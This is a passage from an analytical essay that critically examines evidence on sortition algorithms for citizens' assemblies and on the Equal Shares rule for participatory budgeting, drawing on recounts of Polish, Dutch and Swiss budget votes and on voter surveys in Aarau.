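In the honest ten-person pool, equal treatment of the X members gives 1/0.4 + 0.4/0.25 = 4.1. If one of them had a chance of only 0.05, the second term would be 8 and the total 10.5. In most of the real pools tested, Goldilocks came close to the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance at the same time. Such a solution might not have existed, so this is a finding about the pools, even though the test again measured Goldilocks on the quantities in its own formula.

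### Who turns up

Even after a fair draw, an assembly may be unrepresentative because some of the people chosen drop out, often just before the first day. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates across 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found disproportionately high rates among young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education. In the ten-person example, if one Y member drops out, no Y volunteers are left to replace her.

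Organisers often keep alternates on standby, and some choose them by selecting a second panel in the same way as the first. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, then choose the alternates expected to restore the quotas best. When tested on the real dropouts from three American assemblies, no method was clearly best. Their full method seemed best in one assembly. A simplified version, which assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out, did better in the other two, though one of those had only one dropout.

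The researchers then simulated many sets of dropouts from their own estimated probabilities, and the full method beat all the others. They acknowledge that this lead is "by construction", because the method minimises the loss they were measuring. They repeated the simulation with five other measures, and the method was among the best on all of them. This makes the result more convincing, but the simulation still assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, and the real dropouts in two of the three assemblies suggest that they were not.

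The method also chooses alternates without any randomness, so some volunteers may have no chance of becoming one, which is the problem Leximin was supposed to solve. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) apply the same approach to choosing a whole panel and find that it often gives people a selection probability of 1. Their alternative chooses a panel that can withstand dropouts while keeping everyone's chance between a minimum and a maximum that the organiser sets. Narrowing that range made the expected deviation from the quotas grow roughly in proportion.

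### As random as the quotas allow

Leximin determines each person's chance of being chosen but not who serves with whom. In its four-panel lottery for the ten volunteers, each of the eight X members always serves with the same partner from X. Suppose four of the eight rent their homes and four own them, and the fixed pairs put renters with renters and owners with owners. No panel would then have one renter and one owner from group X. If all 28 valid panels were equally likely, the chance of having one of each would be 16 in 28, or 57%. Each volunteer's chance is the same under both lotteries, so any metric based only on individual chances would give them the same score.

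De Azevedo and Gölz's algorithm, MaxEntropy, makes every valid panel equally likely. It gives the same result as drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, but much faster. They assembled 86 real pools, and MaxEntropy drew a panel from 78 of them. They then compared it with three older algorithms. The results below are averages over the pools that every algorithm in the comparison could handle, 47 for the first three rows and 39 for the last.

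| | Leximin | Goldilocks | MaxEntropy | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance (higher is better) | 8.0% | 7.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Highest chance (lower is better) | 97.5% | 95.8% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Gini coefficient (lower is better) | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.478 | 0.505 |
| Variety of profiles on the panel (higher is better) | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.914 | 0.908 |

The last row measures variety, as a normalised count of the different combinations of characteristics on a panel. Legacy, which clearly performed worst in the 2021 paper, is very close to first on variety and has the lowest average for the highest chance of selection. Its Gini coefficient is still the worst, but is only about 6 points above Leximin's, compared with a median gap of 12 points in 2021. The newer comparison leaves out pools that at least one algorithm could not process in time, and Legacy could do worst on those pools.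 Even so, an organiser who had read only the 2021 paper would probably expect a larger difference.

MaxEntropy's lead on variety is as suspect as Leximin's lead on the lowest chance, since spreading the draw over all valid panels naturally produces varied ones. De Azevedo and Gölz also ran a more demanding test. They removed one quota category at a time, such as age, and calculated how often each algorithm would satisfy the missing quotas by luck. The test matters because an assembly on housing may need both renters and owners even if nobody set a quota for them. The column-generation versions of Leximin and Goldilocks did worse than MaxEntropy, and in many cases their probability of satisfying the missing quotas was exactly zero.

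The problem comes from the short list of panels, not the fairness target. When the researchers kept Leximin's selection probabilities but spread the draw as widely as possible, variety rose to 0.910 and the missing quotas were easier to meet. An organiser can therefore get nearly all the benefits of both fairness and variety when this combined version can be computed, which was possible for only 48 of the 86 pools.

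A public lottery is harder to arrange with so many possible panels. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, for a pool of 1,000, using a published list of 10,000 panels will, with 99% probability, shift no volunteer's chance by more than 2.5 percentage points. A shift of that size would be about as large as the lowest chance Leximin gave anyone in the two biggest pools of 2021. When they wrote, MaxEntropy was due to be added to Panelot but was not yet available there, so there was no record of organisers choosing it over Leximin.

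### Volunteers and everyone else

All these metrics measure chances within the pool of volunteers, although the case for choosing people by lot is that every resident should have the same chance. Equalising chances within the pool can conflict with that aim. Suppose the organiser of the ten-person example invited 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y, and 8 from X and 2 from Y accepted. Someone invited from X had an 8% chance of volunteering and then a 25% chance of a seat, or 2% overall. Someone invited from Y had a 2% chance of volunteering and was then certain of a seat, which is also 2% overall. The process gave both groups of invitees the same chance, but a metric based on the pool would count it as unfair because the Gini coefficient among the volunteers is 0.3.

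In their 2020 paper, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues aimed for this wider kind of equality. Their algorithm gives each volunteer a chance of selection inversely proportional to their probability of volunteering, so volunteers from reluctant groups are more likely to be chosen. Organisers have data on the people who accepted but not on those who declined, so the researchers had to estimate that probability by comparing volunteers with a general population survey. A year later, several of the same researchers judged the assumptions of this approach incompatible with current practice. The algorithm that organisers adopted equalises chances only among volunteers.

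Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues showed that differences in people's willingness to take part could not make up for Legacy's unequal selection of volunteers. In the median pool, the least favoured volunteer's chance of being chosen was less than a hundredth of the average. For people like her to have the same overall chance as everyone else, they would have to accept invitations more than 100 times as often as the average person. Since average acceptance is 2 to 5%, that would require an impossible rate of 200% or more.

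Equality by Lot, a blog about sortition, objected in *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) that the volunteers are usually very unrepresentative and that quotas only "supposedly" make up for it. Leximin cannot fix this because it selects only from the volunteers. Quotas can correct the balance between graduates and non-graduates, but the few non-graduates who volunteered may still differ in confidence, free time or interest in politics from those who declined.

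### Whether the difference matters to people

Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia write that fairer chances "can bolster the legitimacy" of assemblies. If this means perceived legitimacy, the ten-pool comparison cannot test it, because the researchers calculated probabilities and did not survey people's opinions. De Azevedo and Gölz report finding MaxEntropy simple to explain to practitioners and politicians, which is encouraging but is the designers' own impression.

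Volunteers may not notice the improvement unaided. In the of by for* pool, Leximin raised the lowest chance of selection from practically zero to 4.7%. A volunteer with that chance would still be rejected more than 95% of the time, and she could not tell from a single rejection which algorithm was used. She could notice the improvement if the organiser published everyone's chances, as in Michigan. Researchers could show randomly chosen residents different descriptions of the draw and ask how far they would trust the resulting panel. They could also question volunteers who lose the draw, both before and after it, much as researchers did with voters around a 2023 budget vote in Aarau, Switzerland.

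The algorithm's effect on an assembly's recommendations is harder to establish. Leximin and Legacy meet the same quotas, so their panels are similar on every characteristic the organisers chose to control, and any effect would have to come from other differences between the members. An organiser could draw one panel with each algorithm from the same pool, give both panels the same question and compare their recommendations. But two panels drawn by the same algorithm would also disagree to some extent, so the experiment would need many pairs of panels. This would be expensive because organisers usually pay every participant.

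## Polish and Dutch city budgets: recounting real ballots under another rule

Running pairs of assemblies side by side is expensive, but researchers can recount the ballots from a participatory budgeting vote under another rule at almost no cost. Only the rule changes, so any difference in the outcome comes from it.

The evaluator still has to choose a metric. In the ten-voter town described earlier, the greedy rule funds A and B, while Equal Shares funds B and C. Here are the town's results on four metrics that researchers have applied to real budgets:

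| | Greedy | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Funded projects that a voter supports, on average | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Voters who support no funded project | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of a voter's choices that win, on average | 60% | 70% |
| Money spent on a voter's choices, on average | 60 | 40 |

Each rule comes first on two of the metrics. The first and third metrics sound almost the same but favor different rules, because the third divides by the number of projects each voter chose. Voters 7 to 10 chose only one project, so funding it raises the share of their chosen projects that are funded from 0 to 100%. Voters 1 to 6 chose two, so losing one lowers their share from 100% to 50%.

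### Wieliczka and Świecie

In April 2023, 6,586 people voted on 64 projects in Wieliczka's ecological budget, worth 1 million złoty (about €220,000). The city used Equal Shares, so the greedy outcome is the hypothetical one in this recount. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues published the comparison together with the results in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023). Their team included the inventors of Equal Shares.

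| | Greedy | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Funded projects | 23 | 30 |
| Voters who support no funded project | 28% | 18% |
| Funded projects that a voter supports, on average | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| Share of a voter's choices that win, on average | 61% | 71% |
| Money spent on a voter's choices, on average | 70,153 zł | 64,048 zł |
| Greatest distance from a resident to a funded project | 6.1 km | 3.4 km |

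*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports the 61% and 71% and calls this metric representation. The 71% is easy to confuse with the share of voters who got something, which was 82%. The amounts in złoty can be calculated from the costs and vote totals in the technical report on the count, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion 2023* (2023). Running the greedy rule by hand on the same totals confirms that it funds 23 projects.

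Nineteen projects win under both rules and take up about three quarters of the money. Under the greedy rule, the rest would have gone to four projects with 1,453 votes in total. Under Equal Shares, it went to 11 projects with 2,414 votes in total, so more of the average voter's chosen projects were funded, unlike in the ten-voter town. But the four greedy projects cost about 64,000 zł each, and the 11 others cost about 23,000 zł each. Equal Shares therefore did about 9% worse when measured by the total cost of the funded projects that the average voter had chosen.

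Flis and colleagues present the rise from 1.47 to 1.61 as higher satisfaction but do not give the money-based average. The omission is surprising because the version of Equal Shares used in Wieliczka measures satisfaction in money.

The two accounts of the count also differ on which popular project lost. Pournaras and colleagues write that one of the top two projects, supported by 8.9% of voters and costing 10% of the budget, went unfunded. In the official table, those numbers match a project to prevent homelessness among dogs, which came third and was funded. The most popular project to lose was a nature trail in the village of Pawlikowice, which came seventh with 496 votes. Many of its supporters had also voted for more popular projects, and paying for those left only 93,900 zł for the trail, which cost 100,000 zł.

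Świecie, a town of 32,800 people, used Equal Shares that September. It funded 17 of 22 projects, while the greedy method would have funded nine. Pournaras and colleagues report that representation rose from 61% to 80%. The second most popular project, supported by 24.4% of voters, would have taken 36.6% of the budget and went unfunded.

The 80% is only three points above chance. When 17 of 22 projects win, a voter who marked her ballot at random would expect 77% of her choices to win. Under greedy, with nine winners, she would expect 41%, and the actual figure was 61%. In Wieliczka, the chance figures are 47% for Equal Shares and 36% for greedy, so representation was about 25 points above chance under both rules. Most of the reported gain in both places therefore comes from funding more projects. Residents may want that, but it is different from matching the winners more closely to the votes.

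Only a few cities had adopted Equal Shares by early 2026, and most of the big Polish budgets still use a greedy rule. The public ballot archive Pabulib, which now holds 2,015 data sets, lists a greedy rule with a minimum threshold for both Łódź's 2025 budget and Warsaw's 2026 budget.

### Seven Polish cities

Most recounts start from elections decided by the greedy rule and calculate what Equal Shares would have funded. Faliszewski and colleagues made this comparison for seven large Polish cities, using an earlier and smaller version of the Pabulib archive. Their most striking result was in Warsaw, where Equal Shares would have cut the exclusion ratio from 16% to 6%. The average Warsaw voter would have got 43% more of the projects she supported, but the money spent on her choices would have been 13% lower, the largest such loss in any of the cities.

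They also calculated an improvement margin, which is the share of voters who do better under the new rule minus the share who do worse. In the ten-voter town, the margin for switching from greedy to Equal Shares is −20%. In the Polish recounts, the margin averaged 59% when satisfaction was measured by the number of projects and 17% when it was measured by money. By the money measure, more voters gained than lost but average satisfaction fell, so the losers typically lost more than the gainers gained.

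The two Warsaw exclusion figures, 16% and 6%, were calculated as if all the city's projects competed in a single pool. Warsaw splits its budget among districts and holds a separate vote in each, with another vote for citywide projects, so neither figure is an actual result.

Pooling can make a large difference by itself. In 2021, Warsaw had two proposals for Modlińska Street. New plants, a citywide project, got 12,463 votes and would have cost 435,000 zł. New pavement, a project in the Białołęka district, got 1,932 votes and cost 630,000 zł. Even within Białołęka, more than twice as many voters wanted the plants as wanted the pavement, but the city funded only the pavement because the two projects competed in separate votes.

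A single pool could leave some districts with nothing, so Faliszewski and colleagues compared each district's share of the money with its share of the voters. Under Warsaw's current arrangement, the two differ by 41% on average. With a single pool, the gap would be 20% under Equal Shares but still 41% under the greedy rule, so the improvement in Warsaw depends on changing the rule. In Zabrze, most of the improvement comes from pooling, which would cut the gap from 124% to 41% under the greedy rule. Equal Shares would reduce it only slightly further, to 38%.

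The advantage of Equal Shares also depends on which greedy rule it is compared with. The usual one ranks projects by votes alone, while another ranks them by votes per złoty. The results of this second version differed only slightly from those of the Equal Shares variant that counts projects instead of money. Equal Shares left out slightly fewer voters and spread influence slightly more evenly, but gave a lower average benefit.

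Much of the improvement over current practice may therefore come from taking cost into account, which a city could do with a much simpler rule. In the ten-voter town, ranking by votes per unit of cost would fund B first and leave A and C tied for second. But such rules favour small, cheap projects even more than the money-based version of Equal Shares does.

### Thirty-five votes in Amsterdam

*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, a master's student project by Pelle Nelissen, is a useful check because it covers a different country. The city supplied data on 43 neighbourhood votes held between 2019 and 2022. Nelissen excluded votes with missing data, fewer than 100 voters or fewer than 10 projects, which left 35.

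Equal Shares would have allocated 17% or 21% of the average budget differently from the greedy rule, depending on how leftover money was handled. The share of voters with at least one winning project would have risen from 94% to 96% or 97%, an increase of around 70 people in a typical vote with about 3,000 participants. Satisfaction, measured in money, would have been more equal but slightly lower on average.

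In the vote with the median effect, held in Noord Oost in 2022, both rules fund the same 14 projects. Greedy adds a garden for €59,000, while Equal Shares adds 11 projects that together cost slightly less, including a fashion show, a walking group and sports for immigrant women.

Nelissen concludes that most voters in this neighbourhood should prefer the greedy outcome, based on a chart that ranks voters from least to most satisfied. This seems to conflict with the Polish improvement margins, which were positive even when satisfaction was measured in money. But the chart shows how evenly a rule spreads satisfaction. It does not necessarily show how many individuals gain or lose, which the improvement margin measures.

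The gain in Amsterdam is small partly because almost every voter had already voted for at least one winning project. In Pabulib's data on the West district's 2021 vote, only 30 of 12,283 voters had no winning project, and the average voter had eight. In Łódź in 2022, 35,298 of 90,494 voters had none. A city like Łódź has far more to gain from a new rule, so a percentage from Warsaw or Amsterdam is a poor guide to the gain elsewhere.

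### What to do with the leftover money

In the seven Polish cities, Equal Shares without a completion method used only 32% of the money in citywide votes and 50% in district votes, so much of the final outcome depends on which completion method a city chooses.

Wieliczka used notional increases. An equal share of the budget was about 152 zł per voter. The program raised it one złoty at a time to about 313 zł and stopped there because one more złoty would have produced a list of projects costing over 1 million zł. At that final share, the 376 supporters of an outdoor "green lesson" project had 49,998 zł left between them, 2 zł short of its 50,000 zł cost. Even if they had had enough, the city couldn't have added the project to the other winners, because less than 5,000 zł of the real budget remained.

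Faliszewski and colleagues tested three ways of spending the leftover money. Finishing with the greedy rule gave a slightly higher average benefit than raising the notional shares, but left out more voters and spread influence less evenly. The third method, which makes any project affordable by assuming that every voter likes every project at least a tiny amount, did worst on every metric. For the money-based version of the rule, raising the shares had a large advantage.

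They recommended that method, with greedy used for whatever remained, and compared it with ordinary greedy on the same ballots. Choosing the best of three versions and testing it on the same data probably makes Equal Shares look slightly better than it is. The gap in Warsaw is too large for this to explain, but a city that completes the rule differently shouldn't expect to match the published figures.

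### Metrics that repeat a rule's own aim

The design of the rules made some of these results almost certain, as it did for Leximin and the lowest chance of selection. The greedy rule, which funds projects in order of votes, brings the total money spent on voters' choices to within one project of the highest possible amount, so it will nearly always win on that metric. Equal Shares gives everyone the same spending power, so a good score on power inequality mostly confirms that the rule works as intended.

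Metrics that neither rule uses in its calculations provide more convincing evidence. In Wieliczka, the greedy rule would have funded nothing in the south of the municipality, while Equal Shares avoided this without using project locations.

Another test compares each project category's share of the votes with its share of the money. In Warsaw's district votes, Faliszewski and colleagues found that the two shares were closer under Equal Shares than under Greedy in 93% of cases. In the district of Bielany in 2020, education received 33% of the votes. Greedy spent 5% of the budget on it, and Equal Shares would have spent 26%. Nelissen ran a similar test on the 15 Amsterdam votes with recorded categories and found no statistically significant difference, so the Warsaw result may not hold everywhere.

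All of these metrics are also limited by approval ballots, which do not record how strongly a voter supports a project. One of Wieliczka's winning projects was a set of nesting boxes for swifts that cost 600 zł. If satisfaction is measured by the number of funded projects, a voter gets as much from the nesting boxes as from a 100,000 zł park, but if it is measured by money, she gets 167 times as much from the park. Both assumptions are implausible, and there is no way to tell from the ballots which is closer to the truth.

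A few people in Wieliczka voted for all 64 projects. Each counts as having 30 successes, which raises the average, though they may not have cared about any project in particular. Half of the voters chose only one project. They may not have cared about any others, or may have come to support a neighbour's proposal and ignored the rest of the list.

### Ballots cast under a different rule

Wieliczka's results show one reason why people might vote differently under another rule. Supporters of the nature trail fell 6,100 zł short after 43% of them also voted for a more popular green-space project and contributed 40,000 zł of their notional money to it. If some of them had left that project off their ballots, more of their money would have remained for the trail. Residents who understand Equal Shares therefore have a reason to leave out projects they expect to win anyway. Leaving out a project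 saves no money under greedy, so a recount of greedy ballots does not capture this behaviour.

Organisers also adapt to the voting rule. According to *Świecie 2023*, the town required everyone to choose at least three projects, partly because so many people in Wieliczka had chosen only one. It also excluded any project whose share of the voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. This removed a project that 14.7% of voters supported but that would have taken 48.2% of the money. A recount of Świecie's ballots under greedy therefore uses ballots that the town designed for Equal Shares, and greedy might have done better with ballots collected by a city that used greedy.

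Proposals may change as well, and neither rule would then face the list of projects in the recount.

### Less money for public works

Large public works are the projects most likely to lose funding in a switch to Equal Shares. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*, recounted 345 elections from the Pabulib archive in which each project had labels such as public space, education or welfare. Compared with the greedy rule, Equal Shares reduced the average share of spending on public space by 7 percentage points, on urban greenery by 6 and on transit and roads by 5. The share for education rose by about 10 points, and the shares for culture and welfare also rose.

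They call these changes impact loss and impact gain, but they did not measure any project's effects. A park counts as having an impact on greenery because of its label, whether or not anyone uses it. The comparison shows that Equal Shares moves money between categories, but it doesn't show whether residents end up better or worse off.

The paper also measures novelty, counting a project as novel if it wins under one rule but loses under the other. Education, culture and welfare make up a larger part of the novel projects under Equal Shares, and public works a larger part under the greedy rule. The idea itself doesn't have to be new, so a proposal submitted every year can still count as novel if only one rule funds it.

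Maharjan and colleagues still defend the rule. They write that their inquiry does not claim any faulty design, and that the categories that lose money were over-represented under greedy, meaning that greenery, for example, made up a larger share of the winners than of the proposals. That is a weak standard of fairness, since residents may vote for parks more than for other things. The share of votes, which Faliszewski and colleagues used for Warsaw, is a better baseline.

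Their other defence is that organisers can limit the loss by encouraging smaller proposals, such as one stretch of bike lane at a time instead of a whole network. This could work for bike lanes but is less promising for a bridge, which is useless until finished.

As evidence, they cite Wieliczka, where public space gained 6 points instead of losing 7. The researchers attribute this gain to the city's budget being only for ecological projects, so most proposals concerned the environment, greenery or public space. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether an ordinary budget could avoid the loss.

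### From ballots to satisfied voters

AGH University in Kraków, where Faliszewski works, announced after the Wieliczka vote that "more voters are satisfied" with Equal Shares than with earlier methods. The published analysis contains no survey of voters. It shows that, with the same ballots, the greedy rule would have left roughly 650 more people with none of the projects they voted for. This is strong evidence of its kind, because the calculation uses every ballot and anyone who repeats it should get the same answer. Researchers can also say that the pattern is common, because they have data from hundreds of budget votes in several cities.

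Recounting ballots cannot show whether voters were satisfied with the winning projects; that requires other data. Faliszewski suggests that people who get none of the projects they voted for may be disappointed and less motivated to vote the following year. This is plausible, and a city could test it by recording whether those people vote again, but one year's ballots are not enough. The ballots also don't show what the 496 supporters of the nature trail thought of the outcome. Many of them got another project they had voted for, and some may have considered that a fair exchange.

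## Aarau 2023: surveying voters before and after a budget vote

Aarau, a Swiss city of about 22,000 people, used Equal Shares for its first participatory budget in 2023. Researchers surveyed voters before and after the vote, asking which voting rule they preferred and which they found fairer. The University of Fribourg, the University of Leeds and ETH Zurich worked with the city on the project, with support from the Swiss National Science Foundation.

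### From 161 ideas to 17 winners

The city offered CHF 50,000. In the five weeks from 13 February, people submitted 161 ideas online, against a target of 100, according to *Stadtidee*, the city's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025). City staff checked which ideas were feasible, some proposers withdrew their ideas or merged them with others, and 33 projects went to a vote between 12 and 25 June.

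Each voter had ten points to distribute among at least three projects, so a single project could get at most eight of them. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports 1,703 voters, including immigrants and young people over 15. The city had hoped for 5,000. Anyone with a valid Swiss social security number could take part, and only 1,330 of the voters lived in Aarau, about 6% of the city's residents.

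Seventeen projects won, at a total cost of CHF 49,400. The most expensive was a series of summer film nights at the public swimming pool, for CHF 10,000. The third most popular project, a habitat for wild bees, lost. It would have cost CHF 20,000, or 40% of the budget. An equal share of the budget was about CHF 29 per voter, so funding the habitat would have taken the entire initial shares of about 680 people. Every supporter had also given points to at least two other projects, which could use up that supporter's share first. Aarau raised the notional shares to spend the leftover money, but not by enough to fund the habitat.

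*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) compares the 17 winning projects with the seven that the greedy method would have funded. The bee project would have been among the seven. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a page on a website about Equal Shares, the greedy winners would all have been citywide or in the central district, while the actual winners covered every district.

As with the Polish recounts, the greedy result is hypothetical, and in Aarau there is reason to doubt that the ballot would have been the same under greedy. The city used its website and workshops to explain Equal Shares to voters and proposers, and emphasised that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. This gave proposers a reason to keep costs down before anyone voted.

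Pournaras and colleagues also compared Aarau with 345 earlier budget votes. Those cities had used the greedy method, so people proposed projects and voted under the rule that decided the outcome. But Aarau was the only city in the comparison that used Equal Shares. It also had a small budget, a ten-point ballot, a first-time process and help from three universities, and no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the rule from everything else about a single city. Pournaras credits fair voting methods with producing new, cost-effective ideas, especially in welfare, education and culture. However, Aarau offered CHF 50,000 and advised people to keep their ideas inexpensive, which would probably have led to cost-effective ideas under any rule.

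A small side study tested whether the results matched what people wanted. Seventy-three voters were shown random pairs of projects and chose the one they preferred from each. Pfasyl Aargau, which had received the most points in the real vote, also came first in this study. The next three were a culture festival for CHF 15,000, a shared garden for CHF 2,500 and a water playground for CHF 25,000. Of these three, only the garden had won funding. The ranking is rough because the 1,682 comparisons amount to only about three for each possible pair of projects, but it suggests that Pfasyl Aargau was not the only expensive project with real support.

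### What the two surveys asked

The entry survey had 3,593 respondents, more than twice the number who later voted, and the exit survey had 808. The researchers could follow apparently only 252 people through every stage, since percentages such as the 53.17% who said they understood the calculation correspond to whole numbers of people out of 252.

Pournaras and colleagues report a large change in opinion:

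| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred Equal Shares to the standard greedy method | 54% | 80% |
| Found Equal Shares fairer | 45% | 89% |

The changes are much too large to be sampling noise, since the margin of error on each percentage is about six points or less with 252 people. They also cannot come from a difference in who responded, because the same people answered both times.

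But the two surveys did not ask the same question:

| | Entry survey | Exit survey |
|---|---|---|
| Example shown | An invented vote with five projects and five voters | Aarau's results under each method |
| Methods offered | "Most votes", "most of the budget" and "satisfy most voters" | Greedy and two versions of Equal Shares |
| Form of answer | Rank all three | Choose one |
| When | Before people could submit ideas | After the result |

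Residents may have had little interest in five invented projects. A few months later, they chose between a list of seven real projects and a list of 17 that included something for every district. The second question used a much more attractive example of Equal Shares, so people could have answered it differently without changing their opinion of the two rules. The researchers could have checked this by showing some people the invented example again in the exit survey.

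The answer options may have added to the rise. The exit survey offered the standard greedy method and two versions of Equal Shares, one that spent the leftover money by the greedy rule and one that raised the notional shares, as Aarau had done. The analysis reduces these options to two methods, standard and Equal Shares. If it counted a vote for either version as support for Equal Shares, someone answering at random would support Equal Shares two times in three. In the entry survey, a random ranking would put Equal Shares ahead of greedy only half the time. Compared with two thirds, the 89% who found Equal Shares fairer is still high, but the 80% who preferred it is less impressive than it looks.

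The entry survey may have been biased in the other direction, because "Satisfy most voters" is a very flattering label for a voting rule. Even so, fewer than half of respondents then thought Equal Shares was fairer than greedy, which makes the later 89% more surprising and the reason for the change more interesting.

### What else happened between the surveys

Pournaras writes that the surveys took place "right before and after voting". But the entry questionnaire said that people would be able to submit ideas "in this spring", so it was written for people who had not yet seen the idea phase, let alone the June ballot. By the exit survey, respondents had also been through months of flyers, workshops, press coverage and explanations of Equal Shares.

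Some of that material promoted Equal Shares. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* describes how the city's website explained the rule before the vote and showed how the budget was divided between districts afterwards. The website emphasized that Equal Shares had funded 17 projects instead of seven and that every district had received some money. Respondents who read this and then chose Equal Shares as the fairer method may have been repeating what the city had told them.

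The study had no control group to separate these influences. A suitable one would have been similar people who answered both surveys without going through an Equal Shares vote, ideally in another town that used greedy. If their support for Equal Shares had stayed near 54% even after they saw a list of 17 winners beside a list of seven, the claim that using the rule increases support for it would be much stronger, while a similar rise would have shown that experience of the vote had little effect.

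Respondents also chose whether to continue. The exit survey had fewer than a quarter as many respondents as the entry survey, and only 7% of the original group could be linked across every stage. People who were bored or annoyed by the process had less reason to fill in another long questionnaire. Odermatt and colleagues call the survey sample representative, which may be true of the people first questioned but not necessarily of those who stayed to the end. In *Engagement in a Participatory Budgeting Process with a Non-Majoritarian Voting Method*, Hänggli Fricker and Pournaras, both members of the Aarau team, acknowledge that participatory budgeting tends to attract well-educated or politically active people.

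The researchers who evaluated the process had also helped design it. Preliminary results from a laboratory experiment, described in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, "directly informed" the choice of the ten-point ballot, Equal Shares and the explanations on the website. Such cooperation may be the only way to get a city to try a new rule, and the researchers are open about it. But they had a stake in the answers, and they decided how to describe each method and which examples to show. An outside team could have run the exit survey at little extra cost.

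Random assignment can deal with part of this problem, as another Swiss study shows. *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy* (2023) asked people to rate the legitimacy of invented budget processes. The processes differed in whether residents could make proposals, how they could vote and whether the decision matched the respondent's own view. Such an experiment varies these features independently, so researchers can estimate the effect of the voting method separately from the effect of getting one's way. The Aarau surveys could not do that, because everyone took part in the same vote and saw the same result. However, respondents in the experiment judge a process that never happened and have no project of their own at stake.

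### Winners, losers and acceptance

The most interesting claim about Aarau is that people who lost also came to favour the rule. Pournaras and colleagues distinguish winners from losers in three ways:

- They calculate how well the winning projects represent each voter's choices, then compare the quarter of voters with the best representation with the quarter with the worst.
- They repeat this using only projects that win under one rule and lose under the other.
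- They compare supporters with non-supporters.

Combining these groups with people's satisfaction gives 24 comparisons of which method people preferred and which they found fairer. According to Pournaras, even voters who did not win preferred fair voting methods and found them fairer.

The second way of identifying losers is the most useful. It finds people, such as supporters of the wild bees project, who lost something because Aarau used Equal Shares instead of the greedy rule. If they still think Equal Shares is fairer, they are supporting a rule against their own interest. The first way mixes them with people whose projects would have lost under either rule, and who have no particular reason to prefer the greedy rule.

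The survey's "losers", the worst-represented quarter, may still have got one or two of their projects. Someone who picked three of the 33 projects at random would have had a 90% chance of choosing at least one of the 17 winners. With seven winners, the chance would have been 52%. Equal Shares in Aarau therefore left few voters with nothing, which is a success in itself but gave the survey few complete losers to question. The groups were also small. A quarter of 252 is 63 people, and a percentage based on so few can easily be 12 points off.

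Preferring a rule is also different from accepting its result. A supporter of the bees could prefer Equal Shares in general and still consider this decision a bad one, or prefer greedy and accept the result because the city had announced the rule in advance. Surveys therefore have to ask about acceptance directly, as the ones in Aarau did. The entry survey asked people to imagine that they had voted for two projects and that none, one or both had won, then to rank the methods by how far each would make them accept the outcome. The exit survey asked people to rate the statements "I am satisfied with the outcome" and "I accept the outcome" from 0 to 10.

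The exit ratings are the better measure here because a person can rank one method as the easiest to accept and still might reject the outcome under all three. The most informative figure would be the average acceptance rating among people whose favourite project would have won under the greedy method. The headline percentages for preference and fairness can't replace it.

Related research gives a reason to expect this rating to be lower than the winners'. In *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, Fricker, Wellings and Zai (2024), with several co-authors, used data from four Swiss studies to examine input, throughput and output legitimacy. They found that people judge a routine budget decision as a whole but assess the three kinds of legitimacy separately when the process is new, as in participatory budgeting. How fair the process seemed mattered in both settings.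 People saw Equal Shares as fairer than the greedy method, and its use shifted attention towards the fairness of the procedure. But a fair process could not fully make up for dissatisfaction with the outcome.

That result is more cautious than the claim that losers prefer Equal Shares, but the two are compatible, because a fair rule may make losing less disappointing without making the loser happy. The agreement between the studies only modestly supports the Aarau findings, because two members of the Aarau team, Wellings and Hänggli Fricker, also worked on the paper about the four studies.

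### A prediction model and a causal claim

Pournaras describes the Aarau research as "grounded on causal inference" and contrasts it with work that risks finding "spurious correlations". He writes that the team could determine which human factors "causally explain" people's choice of method, but the technical supplement describes a less ambitious analysis.

The researchers used personal traits recorded in the surveys to predict whether each person would favour greedy both times, favour Equal Shares both times, switch from greedy to Equal Shares, or switch the other way. They tried several kinds of machine learning model, including decision trees and a small neural network. They then removed one trait at a time and considered it important if the predictions became much less accurate.

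This procedure shows which traits help to predict an opinion, not which ones cause it. Suppose that parents of young children tend to value compromise, and that they favour Equal Shares because they like small neighbourhood projects. A question about compromise would then help the model to predict who favours Equal Shares, even though teaching other people to value compromise would not change their opinion of the rule.

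The 2025 article also claims that fair voting methods work by "promoting stronger democratic values for citizens such as altruism and compromise". The model doesn't test this, because it uses traits to predict support for Equal Shares and doesn't measure whether Equal Shares changes those traits. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure altruism before and after the vote and compare the change with the change in a city that used the greedy method. One of the relevant questions, whether people would rather the winning projects met their own needs or those of others, appeared only in the exit survey, so the answers could reflect how people felt about the result as much as any lasting value.

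A city could still use a model based on these traits to plan its publicity, since that only requires predicting who will object to Equal Shares.

### Liking the result without understanding the rule

Other answers in the exit survey were much less enthusiastic than the headline result. Only 53% of respondents said they understood how Equal Shares had calculated the winners, and only 41% thought it fair that popular projects can be harder to fund.

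The 41% is hard to reconcile with the 89% who found Equal Shares fairer, because passing over some popular projects is how Aarau could pay for 17 projects instead of seven. One plausible explanation is that people judged the lists of projects rather than the rules. Seventeen projects spread over the whole city looked fairer than seven that did not cover it, but many of the same people may have disliked the principle behind the longer list when a question described it.

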